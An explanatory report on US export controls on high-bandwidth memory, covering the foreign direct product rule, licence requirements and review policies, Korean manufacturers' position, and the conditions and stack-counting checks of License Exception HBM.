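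"Listed" means that the technology or software has one of the classification numbers set out in 734.9(h). There were 19 of these in the Bureau of Industry and Security's August 2024 edition of the summary table. The December rule added eight:

- for software, 3D901, 3D992, 3D993 and 3D994;
- for technology, 3E901, 3E992, 3E993 and 3E994.

BIS called these additions conforming changes. The same rule had created new control-list entries for chipmaking equipment and moved some machines into them, so the related software and technology needed new numbers too. Without the additions, a machine might have dropped out of the test just because BIS had reclassified the technology behind it. The test already included broad categories such as 3E001 and 3E991, which cover much of the technology for chipmaking equipment, so the eight new numbers probably bring few additional Korean stacks under US law.

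The December edition of the summary table is unreliable on this point because BIS renumbered the footnotes but left the old numbers in the row for the plant route of 734.9(h). Those numbers now lead to a list of chipmaking machines, so a reader would conclude that the plant route does not cover HBM. The text of the regulation takes precedence over the table, and it includes all of 3A090 under both routes.

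### A Korean stack, step by step

Suppose SK hynix makes a stack of HBM3E in South Korea and sells it to a packaging company in China. HBM3E is far above the density threshold, so the stack is on the list of covered items.

SK hynix's chip designers, like those everywhere, depend on design software from a few suppliers, including the American companies Synopsys and Cadence. It is debatable whether using this software satisfies the technology route, because the software directly produces a design, and the chip comes later.

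The plant route avoids the problem. To make DRAM dies, a manufacturer repeatedly deposits thin films on a wafer, etches patterns into them and inspects the results. The American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research are leading suppliers of deposition and etching machines, and a third, KLA, is the leading supplier of inspection machines. The manufacturer uses the same kinds of equipment to etch the holes for the through-silicon vias and fill them with copper. If one essential machine is the direct product of listed US-origin technology, the stack meets the product part. The rule sets no minimum for the number of American machines, their value or their share of the work.

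A manufacturer could not easily avoid the rule by removing American equipment from the wafer factory alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in a note to its equipment rules that producing a chip includes assembly, testing and packaging as well as wafer fabrication, and said it usually treats chips this way under the direct product rules. Under that definition, one American machine for stacking the dies or testing the finished stack would be enough for the rule to apply.

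After studying supply chain data, BIS concluded that one can presume any integrated circuit was made with at least one US tool that counts as a major component. It made this presumption an official warning sign, or "red flag", only for the equipment rules, so Samsung and SK hynix face no formal presumption under 734.9(h). But the finding was about chip factories in general, and an HBM stack consists of chips, so either company would need unusually good evidence to argue that its own factories were different.

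The destination part of the rule requires "knowledge", which in the EAR includes having reason to know. SK hynix meets this requirement in the example because it knows that its customer is in China. The stack is therefore subject to the EAR, and SK hynix needs a licence unless an exception applies.

A distributor or packaging company may not know which machines the manufacturer used. It can ask its supplier for a written certificate stating that the item would be subject to the EAR if it went to a covered destination or user. BIS provides a model certificate but does not require it, and does not consider a certificate a sufficient check on a suspicious order.

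A stack that Micron makes in the United States does not need this analysis, because it is a US-origin item and remains subject to the EAR wherever it goes. But Micron also has memory factories in Taiwan and Japan. A stack made there is foreign-made even though Micron is a US company, so it faces the same test as a Korean one. It would probably meet that test by the technology route as well as the plant route, since Micron can use manufacturing processes it developed in the United States.

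### The two equipment rules

The "Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions" named in the December 2024 document's title were for chipmaking equipment, not HBM. BIS added one rule for certain advanced machines going to China and other arms-embargoed countries, and another for a wider range of machines going to companies marked with footnote 5 on the Entity List. It chose those companies because they supported, or could support, China's production of advanced chips.

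| | Advanced computing rule, 734.9(h) | Equipment rule, 734.9(k) | Footnote 5 rule, 734.9(e)(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created | October 2022 | December 2024 | December 2024 |
| Main goods | AI processors, computers containing them and, since December 2024, HBM | Certain advanced chipmaking machines | A wider range of chipmaking machines |
| Link to the United States | Technology route or plant route | Either route, or the machine contains a chip made with US tools | Either route, or the machine contains a chip made with US tools |
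| Destination or buyer, December 2024 | Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and companies with headquarters in Macau or D:5 | Macau and D:5 | Companies marked with footnote 5 |
| Exclusion for allied suppliers | None for HBM | Yes | Yes, for most items |

The equipment rules require a looser link to the United States. A machine can fall under them because it contains a single chip from a factory with American tools, even if the machine's maker used no American tools. BIS presumes that every chip comes from such a factory, so the rules cover almost any modern machine of the listed types. Section 734.9(h) has no "contains" test, but one is hardly necessary for HBM because the stack is itself made of chips.

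The equipment rules make it harder for Chinese companies to build factories that could produce HBM, while 734.9(h) covers finished HBM stacks from factories that already exist. A Korean company that makes chipmaking machines has to study the equipment rules, but those rules do not determine whether Samsung can sell a stack to a Chinese customer.

### How the destination part became worldwide

When HBM came under 734.9(h), the rule used the destination test BIS had adopted in 2023. It covered items that the seller knew were going to Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, except countries also in the partner groups A:5 or A:6. BIS uses D:1 for national security concerns and D:4 for missile technology. The rule also covered items that would go into another product bound for those countries, unless that product was EAR99, the label for goods subject to the EAR but not on the control list. It also covered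 sales anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule appears to cover a loose memory stack sold to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Europe. A note in the rule's text applies the requirements whenever such a company is a party to the transaction, whether as purchaser, intermediary, recipient or end user. Read alone, BIS's table suggests that the sale might not be covered, because it places the words about sales anywhere in the world under the heading for items that go into another product.

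An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. BIS required licences for HBM only when it was going to Macau or a D:5 country, or to a company headquartered in one of them. A Korean stack going to an unrelated company in any other D:1 country would have been subject to the EAR but would not have needed a licence on account of its destination.

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence, with various exceptions, to send the most advanced AI processors to any country. This requirement did not include HBM (3A090.c). BIS described it a few days later as covering 3A090.a, 4A090.a (computers containing the most advanced processors) and related items. But the AI Diffusion Rule also extended the destination part of 734.9(h), which also governs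 HBM, to the whole world.

Companies did not have to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule until 15 May 2025, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did this through guidance, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, which, according to Morrison Foerster, left it unclear which parts still applied, especially those that had restated earlier BIS policy. One doubt was whether the 2023 licence requirement still covered Chinese companies' foreign offices. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (Wise, 2026) reports that BIS settled this only on 31 May 2026, with guidance that the requirement still applied to those companies wherever they were.

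The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 and wrote that the rule "has never been enforced". But BIS kept a few pieces of it. Morrison Foerster lists the worldwide scope of 734.9(h) among them, so that provision is now in ordinary operation.

The effect is clearest when SK hynix sells a stack to a packaging company in Taiwan for a processor bound for an American data centre. Taiwan is not in D:1, D:4 or D:5, so under the December 2024 text this stack was outside the EAR. Now it is subject to the EAR from the start, although it still needs no licence just to go to Taiwan.

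In practice the change is smaller than "worldwide" suggests. If the Taiwanese company resold the stack to China, it would know the destination, so the old text would also have covered the resale. The new text matters more when nobody knew at the first sale where the stack would end up, because US jurisdiction no longer depends on proving that knowledge. The new text also makes future controls easier to write. To require licences for Korean HBM going to another country, BIS would only have to change the licence requirement, since 734.9(h) already covers the shipment.

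### Korea's position

South Korea has no exemption from the HBM control. For chipmaking equipment, BIS exempted suppliers in listed partner countries unless they belonged to a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. For advanced machines, it also exempted suppliers in any other country with equivalent controls. South Korea was not on the list, so its equipment makers were not automatically exempt, but it could have secured the exemption for advanced machines by adopting equivalent controls.

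Korean memory makers cannot use the exclusions for equipment. BIS put those exclusions in 742.6(a)(6)(i)(A), which covers equipment, and placed the licence requirement for HBM in a separate paragraph, (B), with no such exclusion. South Korea had no equivalent control on HBM in December 2024. Even if it had adopted an identical one, Samsung would still have needed an American licence as well as a Korean one. The main concession to Korean companies is License Exception HBM, which they can use because South Korea belongs to Country Group A:5.

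The Korean government's public response was mild. Its trade ministry said in December 2024 that the control could have some effect on Korean HBM producers, but that they could limit the effect by switching to forms of export that the US rules allow. The ministry did not dispute that the United States could regulate the sales.

Samsung was the main loser because, on Wang's estimate, a fifth of its HBM revenue came from China. SK hynix sold most of its HBM to Nvidia, so losing Chinese customers mattered much less to it. Samsung reported lower HBM sales for the first quarter of 2025, which it attributed to export controls on AI chips and to customers delaying orders while they waited for an improved version of its HBM3E. It did not separate the two effects, so the figures do not show how much the HBM control cost it.

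Neither Samsung nor SK Hynix could easily defy the rule. Both need new American machines, spare parts and servicing to keep their factories running, and their largest HBM customers are American. Defying the rule would put all of this at risk for sales to China, which bought only a small part of the world's HBM.

### The dispute over extraterritorial reach

China's commerce ministry condemned the December 2024 package as an abuse of export controls and accused the United States of interfering in trade between China and third countries. The complaint fits HBM well, because South Korea and China have the most obvious claim to regulate a Korean company's sale of Korean memory to a Chinese buyer. The American connection may be a machine that the Korean company bought legally years earlier, before anyone had proposed controlling HBM, and used for one of hundreds of manufacturing steps.

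The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reads the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as allowing it to restrict the products of US technology, software and goods when others could use them against US security. It also argues that its direct product rules are limited, because each applies only to particular combinations of goods, destinations and users. This defends the rules under American law but does not address the objection that Congress cannot give an American agency authority over another country's trade. The argument that the rules are limited is also weaker for 734.9(h) now that the destination part of that rule covers the world.

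The stronger argument for the rule is practical. In defending the equipment rules, BIS wrote that foreign companies that also relied on US technology had kept selling China machines that American companies could not. The problem would have been worse for HBM. A control on American exports alone would have stopped Micron and left Samsung and SK hynix free to take its customers, so the United States would have lost sales while China lost almost nothing.

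This also explains why BIS could not easily give South Korea the exclusion it gave partner countries for equipment. BIS justified that exclusion by saying that those governments belong to multilateral export control bodies and have their own legal power to control the machines. South Korea belongs to the same bodies, but if BIS had exempted Korean HBM before Seoul adopted its own control, most of the world's supply would have remained available to China. BIS could have avoided that danger by making the exemption conditional on an equivalent Korean control, and it has not explained why it offered such an exemption for machines but not for memory. A conditional exemption would also have answered part of the sovereignty objection, because South Korea's own government would have refused the sale.

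A longer-term objection is that the rule gives foreign manufacturers a reason to avoid American equipment. BIS is confident that every chip made in today's factories depends on a US tool, but a company that wanted to sell freely to China would have to end that dependence. Samsung and SK hynix are unlikely to do this soon, since they would have to replace every essential American machine, including those for assembly and testing, and prove that they had done so. Chinese manufacturers have a much stronger incentive to avoid American equipment, because they cannot count on being able to buy or repair it.

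The rule as written also covers Chinese manufacturers, which goes beyond what the United States can enforce. It applies to foreign-made items, with no exception for those made in China, and requires a licence for transfers within China as well as shipments to it. If CXMT made an HBM stack with an American etching machine and sold it to a chip designer in the same city, a literal reading would require both companies to have permission from Washington. Samsung and SK hynix obey the rule because they depend on American suppliers and customers, but a Chinese company that has already lost access to both has little reason to apply for a licence.

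## Who needs a licence and how applications are judged

A stack that is above the threshold and subject to US law needs a licence if its destination or the buyer's headquarters is in Macau or a D:5 country. The location of the headquarters also largely determines whether BIS is likely to approve the application.

### The two licence requirements

The first requirement depends on the destination. Under section 742.6(a)(6)(i)(B) of the EAR, anyone sending HBM to Macau or any D:5 country needs a licence, and another is needed if the end user or end use changes once the HBM is there. The recipient's identity doesn't affect this requirement, so an American company needs a licence to send HBM to its own factory in China, just as it would to sell it to a Chinese company.

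The second requirement, in section 744.23(a)(3)(i)(B) of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, depends on the buyer. HBM going to any other country needs a licence if the company it is for, or that company's ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership), has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. Without this requirement, a Chinese chip designer could have ordered HBM through an office in Singapore, or had it delivered to a packaging company in Taiwan.

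The second requirement applies only if the seller has "knowledge" of the buyer's connection at the time of shipment. The destination is on the shipping label, but a buyer can use several holding companies to hide its owners. A seller that makes reasonable enquiries and is deceived has not broken this requirement, but if it later learns of the connection, it needs a licence for the next shipment.

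The two requirements do not overlap, and together they give four possible outcomes:

| Headquarters of the buyer or its ultimate parent | HBM going to Macau or a D:5 country | HBM going anywhere else |
|---|---|---|
| Macau or a D:5 country | Licence needed; BIS presumes denial | Licence needed if the seller has knowledge; BIS intends to presume denial |
| Any other country | Licence needed; BIS presumes approval | No licence needed |

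Other parts of the EAR can add requirements to any of these. The most important is the Entity List, because goods sent to a company on it can need a licence even if they otherwise would not.

### Why HBM needs a licence for fewer countries than processors

The licence requirement for advanced processors covers more countries than the one for HBM. Since 2023, it has applied to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in partner groups A:5 or A:6. When the Bureau of Industry and Security added HBM to the same entry in December 2024, it deliberately gave HBM a "narrower" requirement and amended the processor paragraph to exclude HBM.

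BIS did not give a separate reason for the shorter list of countries, but its reasons for the control as a whole suggest one. A finished processor is useful to anyone who can install it in a server, and a company in another country can rent it over the internet. A loose HBM stack is useless until a packaging company joins it to a processor, and BIS wanted to stop China and other countries of concern from doing that packaging themselves. If a company in a D:1 country makes an advanced AI processor with imported HBM, the finished chip falls under the processor controls, which BIS considered sufficient.

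A longer list would also have interfered with more legitimate trade, since HBM has to cross borders to reach the companies that package it. BIS said it designed the chip controls it has issued since 2022 to avoid significant effects on global commercial supply chains.

The case against the shorter list is that loose HBM can be resold. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledged this risk in the same rule, when it barred HBM from two licence exceptions for processors because someone could divert the memory into chips for training advanced AI. The gap between the two lists widened in November 2026, when BIS added licence requirements for processors going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned customers. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS cited the risk of diversion. BIS made this change in section 742.6(a)(6)(iii),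 which covers processors, and not in the paragraph on HBM.

If Malaysia is a likely route for smuggling AI servers to China, it could be one for memory too. The risk is probably smaller for HBM, because three companies make nearly all of it and few companies have the equipment to use it. An order for a thousand loose stacks from an unknown trading firm in Kuala Lumpur should seem stranger to Samsung than an order for a few servers would to a computer dealer. But spotting such orders this easily depends on the manufacturer selling directly to the user. Once a distributor holds the stock, the next seller may know much less about the market.

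### What "no licence required" means

A note in the December 2024 rule confirms that exporters can ship HBM to a D:1 or D:4 country outside D:5 under the designation "No License Required" (NLR). An exporter uses this designation when it concludes that the EAR do not require a licence for the shipment. BIS does not review or approve the shipment first, so the exporter is responsible if its conclusion is wrong.

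HBM shipped this way is still controlled. The exporter has to put the classification 3A090.c on the commercial invoice so the buyer knows that US restrictions may apply to a resale. The exporter also has to check the end-use and end-user rules in part 744 of the EAR and the embargoes in part 746. If the exporter knows that the buyer will send the HBM on to China, it cannot treat the buyer's country as the destination.

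BIS can also require a licence for a particular buyer without changing the regulations. Under section 744.23(b), it can notify a company that a specific sale needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion. The notice can be oral if written notice follows within two working days. BIS could therefore act quickly against a suspicious buyer in a D:1 country if it learned about the order before the goods left.

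### How BIS judges an application

For HBM going to Macau or a D:5 country, BIS presumes approval if the application is for a company with no headquarters or ultimate parent in those places. It presumes denial for all other applications, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses a licence unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. A Chinese company that wants HBM3E for a data-centre AI processor has almost no chance, because BIS wrote the rule to prevent that use. A maker of network equipment with no AI business might have a better argument, since some network chips also use HBM, but it would still have to overcome the presumption.

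A presumption of approval is much less burdensome, but the seller still can't ship until the licence arrives. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can attach conditions, or refuse if it has evidence against the customer. BIS estimates that its standard application takes about half an hour to complete, so the delay is a greater burden than the form for a factory that needs memory every week. The licence requirement lets BIS learn which foreign-owned plants in China receive HBM and withhold a licence from one that it comes to distrust.

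Any company from outside Macau and Country Group D:5 can qualify for the favourable policy, even if its home country is not a close US ally. A Malaysian or Brazilian company with a plant in China gets the same presumption as a Korean one.

The presumption of approval is for applications "for entities" based outside the listed countries, but BIS did not specify whether this means the packaging plant or its customer. This leaves a common situation unclear, such as when a Korean-owned plant in China wants HBM for a processor that a Chinese company designed and will receive. Given the control's purpose, it probably means the customer, because the Chinese designer would end up with the memory. A seller would be unwise to count on approval just because the plant has a foreign owner.

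The text of the regulation appears to conflict with BIS's stated policy on sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, which come under section 744.23. In the introduction to the December 2024 rule, BIS said it would judge these applications under paragraph (d)(1) of that section, which sets a presumption of denial. But (d)(1) does not apply where (d)(3) does, and (d)(3) provides for case-by-case review of items "specified in ECCN 3A090", except for data-centre items that meet the parameters of 3A090.a. HBM is specified in 3A090 but cannot meet those parameters, which measure arithmetic performance. On a literal reading of the text that BIS posted in February 2025, a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary would get case-by-case review while its parent in Shanghai faced a presumption of denial.

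BIS almost certainly did not intend this mismatch, which probably arose because its 2024 rule added HBM to the licence requirement in section 744.23 without changing paragraph (d). A lawyer could argue that the text of the regulation takes precedence over its introduction. The client would gain little from winning that argument, because BIS can still refuse a licence under case-by-case review and has already stated its policy.

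### Software, technology and foreign employees

The destination requirement also covers software and technology for HBM, under ECCNs 3D001 and 3E001. In export law, technology means the information needed to develop, produce or use a product, such as the design of a base die or the process settings for stacking DRAM. Emailing a controlled design file to China is an export and needs a licence, just as shipping finished stacks does. BIS applies the same two presumptions, so it is likely to approve a foreign company's application to send production instructions to its own Chinese plant, but to refuse an application to license them to a Chinese memory maker.

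The December 2024 rule also clarified that software keys have the same classification as the software they unlock. A key is a code that lets a customer run a program it already has. If sending a Chinese customer a program for developing HBM requires a licence, so does sending a key that renews the customer's access, even if the customer got the program before the control existed.

The headquarters requirement is narrower because it covers only the memory itself (3A090.c). BIS described a review policy for HBM software and technology going to Chinese-owned companies anywhere, but the licence requirement in section 744.23(a)(3)(i)(B) does not cover software or technology. Sending HBM production technology to a Chinese company's laboratory in Germany therefore appears to need no licence under either of the two HBM requirements, although sending it on from Germany to China would need one. This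 gap matters because a file is much easier to pass on unnoticed than a shipment of memory.

BIS was also inconsistent about designs that leave China. It restricts Chinese companies from using US design software to create a processor and then sending the design to certain foreign factories for manufacture. In section 744.23, BIS exempted HBM technology from this restriction, explaining that it was concerned about designs going to logic foundries, which make processors. But a parallel restriction in section 742.6(a)(6)(ii) covers technology for all of 3A090. eCFR's *Regional stability*, the government's online text of that section, contained no such exemption in June 2026. A Chinese company that wanted a factory in one of the covered countries to make its HBM design could therefore need a licence under section 742.6 despite the exemption in section 744.23.

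The software and technology licence requirements do not apply to "deemed exports" or "deemed reexports". Under the EAR, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is normally a deemed export to that person's country. A deemed reexport is the equivalent in a third country, for example when a company in South Korea shows the technology to a Chinese engineer. Micron can therefore employ a Chinese citizen on HBM development in the United States without a licence under this control. The engineer would still need a licence to send the design files to Shanghai, because that is an actual export.

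Under the exclusion, memory makers do not have to seek permission for individual employees. The disadvantage is that an experienced engineer can later join a Chinese competitor and bring years of practical knowledge. The engineer would still need a licence to share controlled technology in China, but BIS is unlikely to find out what people tell their new colleagues.

### Four buyers

The following cases assume that the memory is HBM3E from South Korea. It is well above the density threshold, and it is subject to US law because of how its makers produce it.

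If a chip designer based in Shanghai orders high-bandwidth memory stacks from a Korean seller for a new AI processor, the seller needs a licence because China is in Country Group D:5. BIS presumes denial because the designer's headquarters are also in China. Having the stacks delivered to a packaging company in Taiwan would avoid the destination requirement but not the headquarters requirement, because the memory would still be for a Chinese company.

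The seller also has to check whether the designer is on the Entity List. In the same package as the HBM control, BIS added 140 organisations to the list, including some in South Korea and Singapore as well as China. According to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), these organisations need a licence for everything subject to the EAR, and BIS presumes denial for most of them. The restriction on a listed designer can therefore extend to ordinary memory far below the HBM threshold.

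The designer's subsidiary in Singapore places the same order. Singapore is not in D:5, so the destination requirement doesn't apply, but the subsidiary's ultimate parent is in Shanghai. If the seller knows or has reason to know this, it needs a licence and should expect a refusal. Putting a holding company in a third country between the two would not change the result, because the test depends on where the ultimate parent is.

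In May 2026, BIS settled a doubt about Chinese companies' foreign offices that concerned processors, not HBM. The AI Diffusion Rule had taken the most powerful processors out of the headquarters test, although Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Trump administration officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap. HBM had its own paragraph in section 744.23, and that paragraph kept its December 2024 wording, so a seller could not use the doubt to justify supplying memory to the Singapore subsidiary.

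A Singapore company with a large Chinese investor but no Chinese parent is a harder case. The licence requirement depends on where the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, and a minority shareholder is not ordinarily a parent. The company could therefore buy HBM without a licence if it was acting for itself. If it was buying on behalf of the investor, the memory would be "for" a Chinese company, and whether the sale needed a licence would depend on what the seller knew.

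An American company that wants HBM for its own packaging plant in China needs a licence because the memory is going to a D:5 country, but BIS presumes approval because the plant belongs to a company from outside those countries. If the plant later sells surplus stacks to a Chinese company nearby, the sale is an in-country transfer that needs its own licence, and BIS presumes denial.

The seller must also check a separate restriction on supplying factories that make advanced chips in China. For that restriction, BIS does not count packaging as production if it leaves the chip's technology level unchanged. An ordinary packaging plant should therefore be unaffected, and a company unsure whether its process changes the technology level can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. The foreign direct product rules, however, do count packaging as part of production.

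After checking the buyer and the intended use, a seller can ship HBM as NLR (no licence required) to a Vietnamese company that has no Chinese parent and wants the memory for its own products. The sale needs no licence because Vietnam is outside country group D:5. An advanced processor would have needed one when BIS wrote the HBM rule, because Vietnam was then in group D:1. If the Vietnamese company later wants to send loose stacks to China, it needs a licence itself, even though it is not American and bought the memory from a Korean company.

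This last case depends most on the seller's diligence. A first-time buyer with no packaging equipment and no obvious product that uses HBM should prompt questions. If the seller avoids asking them, BIS can still treat it as having had reason to know, which satisfies the knowledge test. But if the buyer is an established company that gives a plausible answer and then breaks its word, the original seller has probably done nothing illegal.

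### China's retaliation and the trade talks

China retaliated on 3 December 2024, the day after BIS announced the control. Its commerce ministry said that, in principle, it would no longer allow exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. Gallium and germanium are metals used in specialised chips and optical equipment, and China produces most of the world's supply of both. The ministry also tightened its checks on graphite and banned exports of dual-use goods to US military users.

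The Chinese order also applied to companies in third countries, which could be held liable for passing the Chinese materials on to American buyers. China had condemned the US package for interfering in other countries' trade, but it now claimed similar authority over goods that had left its own territory. Its order had a simpler legal basis because it depended on where the materials came from, not on the tools used to make them. China was responding to the whole American package, including the new Entity List additions and equipment controls, so the retaliation does not show how much importance it attached to HBM.

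The trade talks of 2025 give a better indication. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington that they wanted the United States to relax the HBM controls as part of a trade deal, ahead of a possible meeting between presidents Trump and Xi. The newspaper linked the request to the controls making it harder for Huawei and other Chinese companies to develop their own AI chips. BIS had cited this dependence when it introduced the control. The request is some evidence that China needs the memory, because it could have concentrated on finished American processors but raised a component as well, though governments may also ask for things in a negotiation that they do not urgently need.

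After Trump and Xi met in October 2025, China suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports until 27 November 2026. The United States also made concessions but kept the licence requirement for HBM.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain finished processors going to China and Macau. The United States may treat processors more leniently than HBM because a Chinese company that buys an American processor remains an American customer, while one that buys HBM separately can use it to build a competing product. By that reasoning, HBM controls would be one of the last things the United States would trade away.

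BIS does not publish its decisions on individual applications, so outsiders cannot count how many HBM licences it has granted or refused. A foreign-owned plant in China could have received several licences under the presumption of approval without anyone outside the transaction knowing. Outsiders can tell from the published rules that BIS has kept the licence requirement, but not how strictly it has applied the presumptions.

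### The position in late 2026

The destination requirement for HBM in the June 2026 eCFR text is identical to the one BIS issued in December 2024. The rule of 19 November 2026 amended the same section, but the changes BIS described in it concern processors and the data centres that use them.

That rule created a new licence requirement for advanced chips going to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it should prevent companies from using remote access to get around restrictions on physical shipments. The requirement applies when the total processing performance (TPP) at one data centre or a linked group of them exceeds 12,000,000.

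BIS excluded 3A090.c from this requirement, which makes little practical difference. A memory stack has no processing performance to count towards the limit, and a data centre cannot use one until it is part of a processor. The new requirement can apply to that processor, including its memory, when it goes to the data centre. HBM shipped on its own still needs a licence under the two older requirements if it is going to China or to a Chinese company elsewhere.

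China is preparing its own restrictions on exports of memory technology. Downing (2026), in *China’s draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix’s reported patent licensing*, describes a draft rule that would require Chinese government approval to export technology for bonding wafers of 3D NAND, flash memory with storage cells stacked in layers. The rule also covers DRAM technology, but not finished chips or solid-state drives. It could disrupt reported deals for Samsung and SK hynix to license patents from YMTC, China's leading flash manufacturer. The draft does not appear to be a direct response to the HBM control, but it would give China some control over some of the technology that Korean memory makers want to use.

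## Shipments allowed without an individual licence

A company can ship some HBM to China without applying to BIS for a licence if it meets preset conditions. BIS created two such permissions for memory in December 2024: License Exception HBM, in section 740.25 of the EAR, and a Temporary General License, in General Order No. 4. The exception is still in force. The Temporary General License dropped out of the published regulations on 1 January 2026, probably by accident, a year before its stated expiry date.

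### The conditions of License Exception HBM

The exception covers only memory with a bandwidth density below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre, which in practice means first-generation HBM and ordinary HBM2. The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or a country in group A:5, and its ultimate parent must not be in Macau or a D:5 country. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron all meet both conditions. The same conditions apply to anyone who reexports the memory or transfers it within a country, so a Chinese company can't use the exception to resell spare stacks to another company.

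If the memory is going to Macau or a D:5 country, the company that designed the finished chip must buy it directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that distributors create a greater risk of diversion, and that it wanted the exporter to know who the designer was. The designer must also be allowed to receive the memory, which rules out most companies on the Entity List.

The designer pays for the stacks, but the exporter must send them directly to the packaging site, so the designer never holds loose memory. The exporter cannot ship to a distributor, and can ship to another intermediary only if the packaging site has hired it for freight forwarding or customs clearance. Read literally, the rule would exclude an intermediary hired by Samsung, even for the same work.

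The exception also excludes packaging at any "facility" in Macau or a D:5 country where "production" of advanced chips occurs. BIS considers each building a separate facility, but it treats a physical connection between two buildings as a warning sign that advanced production occurs in both. A chipmaker therefore cannot safely receive HBM in a packaging building connected to its advanced wafer factory.

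The meaning of "production" is less clear. Some BIS rules count packaging as production and others do not, and BIS did not specify which meaning applies to the exception. HBM2 is itself an advanced chip under the definition that BIS adopted in the same rule. An 8 GB stack holds 64 gigabits on 92 square millimetres, or about 0.7 gigabits per square millimetre, which is above the limit of 0.288. If packaging such chips counted as producing them, hardly any packaging plant in China could use the exception. BIS wrote detailed conditions for packaging in China, so it presumably meant "production" to cover only wafer fabrication.

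### Trusted packagers and all others

The steps after the stacks arrive depend on who owns the packaging site. BIS trusts a packager if it is headquartered in the United States or a Country Group A:5 or A:6 country and has no ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

| | Trusted packager | Any other packager |
|---|---|---|
| Where the finished parts go | To the designer | Back to the exporter, which sends them on to the designer |
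| Evidence that the memory was used | The packager's written confirmation | The exporter's count of the stacks in the finished parts |
| Limit on the finished part | The processor thresholds in 3A090, unless the Temporary General License allows the packaging | The processor thresholds in 3A090.a and 3A090.b |

Country Group A:6 is a second set of partners that includes Taiwan. TSMC, which does most of the world's advanced packaging of HBM, therefore counts as a trusted packager, although a Taiwanese company cannot be the exporter. A plant's status depends on the company's nationality, wherever the plant is, so trusted sites include an American company's plant in Shanghai but not a Chinese company's plant in Malaysia.

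BIS reasoned that American or allied ownership removes the security concern about a plant's location. The trusted packager must confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and shipped it to the named designer. The companies must keep this confirmation as an export control record and give BIS a copy on request. The exporter doesn't have to compare the number of stacks sent with the number used, and the exception would not automatically require anyone to investigate if a trusted packager lost 2 percent of them.

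Under the exception, the confirmation goes to "the producer of the chips", which could mean the maker of the memory or the maker of the logic die. The memory maker makes more sense, because it is usually the exporter and needs the evidence.

If the packager is not trusted, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies on the exporter to check. The finished parts have to go back to the exporter before the designer can have them. They might not need to go back to Korea, since BIS allows the exporter to pass them to the purchaser by an in-country transfer. Samsung could presumably receive and count them at an office in China. But a memory company still has to take delivery of another company's processors and forward them, which is not part of its normal business.

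### Counting the stacks

Suppose Samsung sends 10,000 stacks of HBM2 to a Chinese packaging company for a chip that uses four, and the packager returns 2,470 finished parts. If every assembly had succeeded, it should have returned 2,500.

- Stacks returned: 2,470 × 4 = 9,880
- Stacks missing: 10,000 − 9,880 = 120
- Discrepancy: 120 ÷ 10,000 = 1.2 percent

A discrepancy of more than 1 percent is a red flag that Samsung has to resolve. If the packager had returned 2,475 parts, the discrepancy would have been exactly 1 percent and would not have been a red flag.

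The 120 missing stacks could be on their way to a maker of AI processors, or they could have been scrapped. One bad joint can ruin all four stacks in a part, so 30 failed assemblies would account for all 120. In that case the discrepancy is the plant's failure rate, and any plant that ruins more than one part in a hundred will raise a red flag without diverting anything. BIS made no allowance for scrap. It compares the stacks sent with those in "finished" parts, and a failed assembly is not obviously finished. A sensible exporter would require the packager to return failed assemblies too, so that it could account for every stack.

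Until Samsung resolves the red flag, it cannot send the 2,470 good parts to the designer. It also cannot send more HBM to that designer, even for packaging elsewhere, or to that packaging plant, even for a different designer. The plant's other customers could lose their supply from Samsung because of an order they had nothing to do with. SK hynix could continue to supply the plant if it had no reason to know about the missing stacks.

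If Samsung cannot resolve the red flag, it has to report to BIS within 60 days of identifying the discrepancy. The report gives:

- the date of shipment, and the quantities sent and returned;
- the name of the designer or consignee;
- the name and address of the packaging site;
- the end use;
- what Samsung has done, or plans to do, about the discrepancy.

The freeze lasts until Samsung has resolved the red flag, even after the report is sent. BIS expected to receive about ten of these reports a year.

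The count is a reasonable check on a single batch, but it has a serious gap because BIS set no deadline for returning the finished parts. A packager could keep 10,000 stacks for a year and say it was waiting for logic dies. The 60 days begin only when the exporter identifies a discrepancy, which is hard to do while the batch is unfinished. To set a deadline, the exporter would have to write a return date into its contract with the packager.

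The exporter also does not have to check that the stacks it counts are the ones it sent. A dishonest packager could put older or defective stacks in some of the parts and keep the good ones. The total would still match, so the exporter would detect the swap only if it tested the parts or read the stacks' identification codes.

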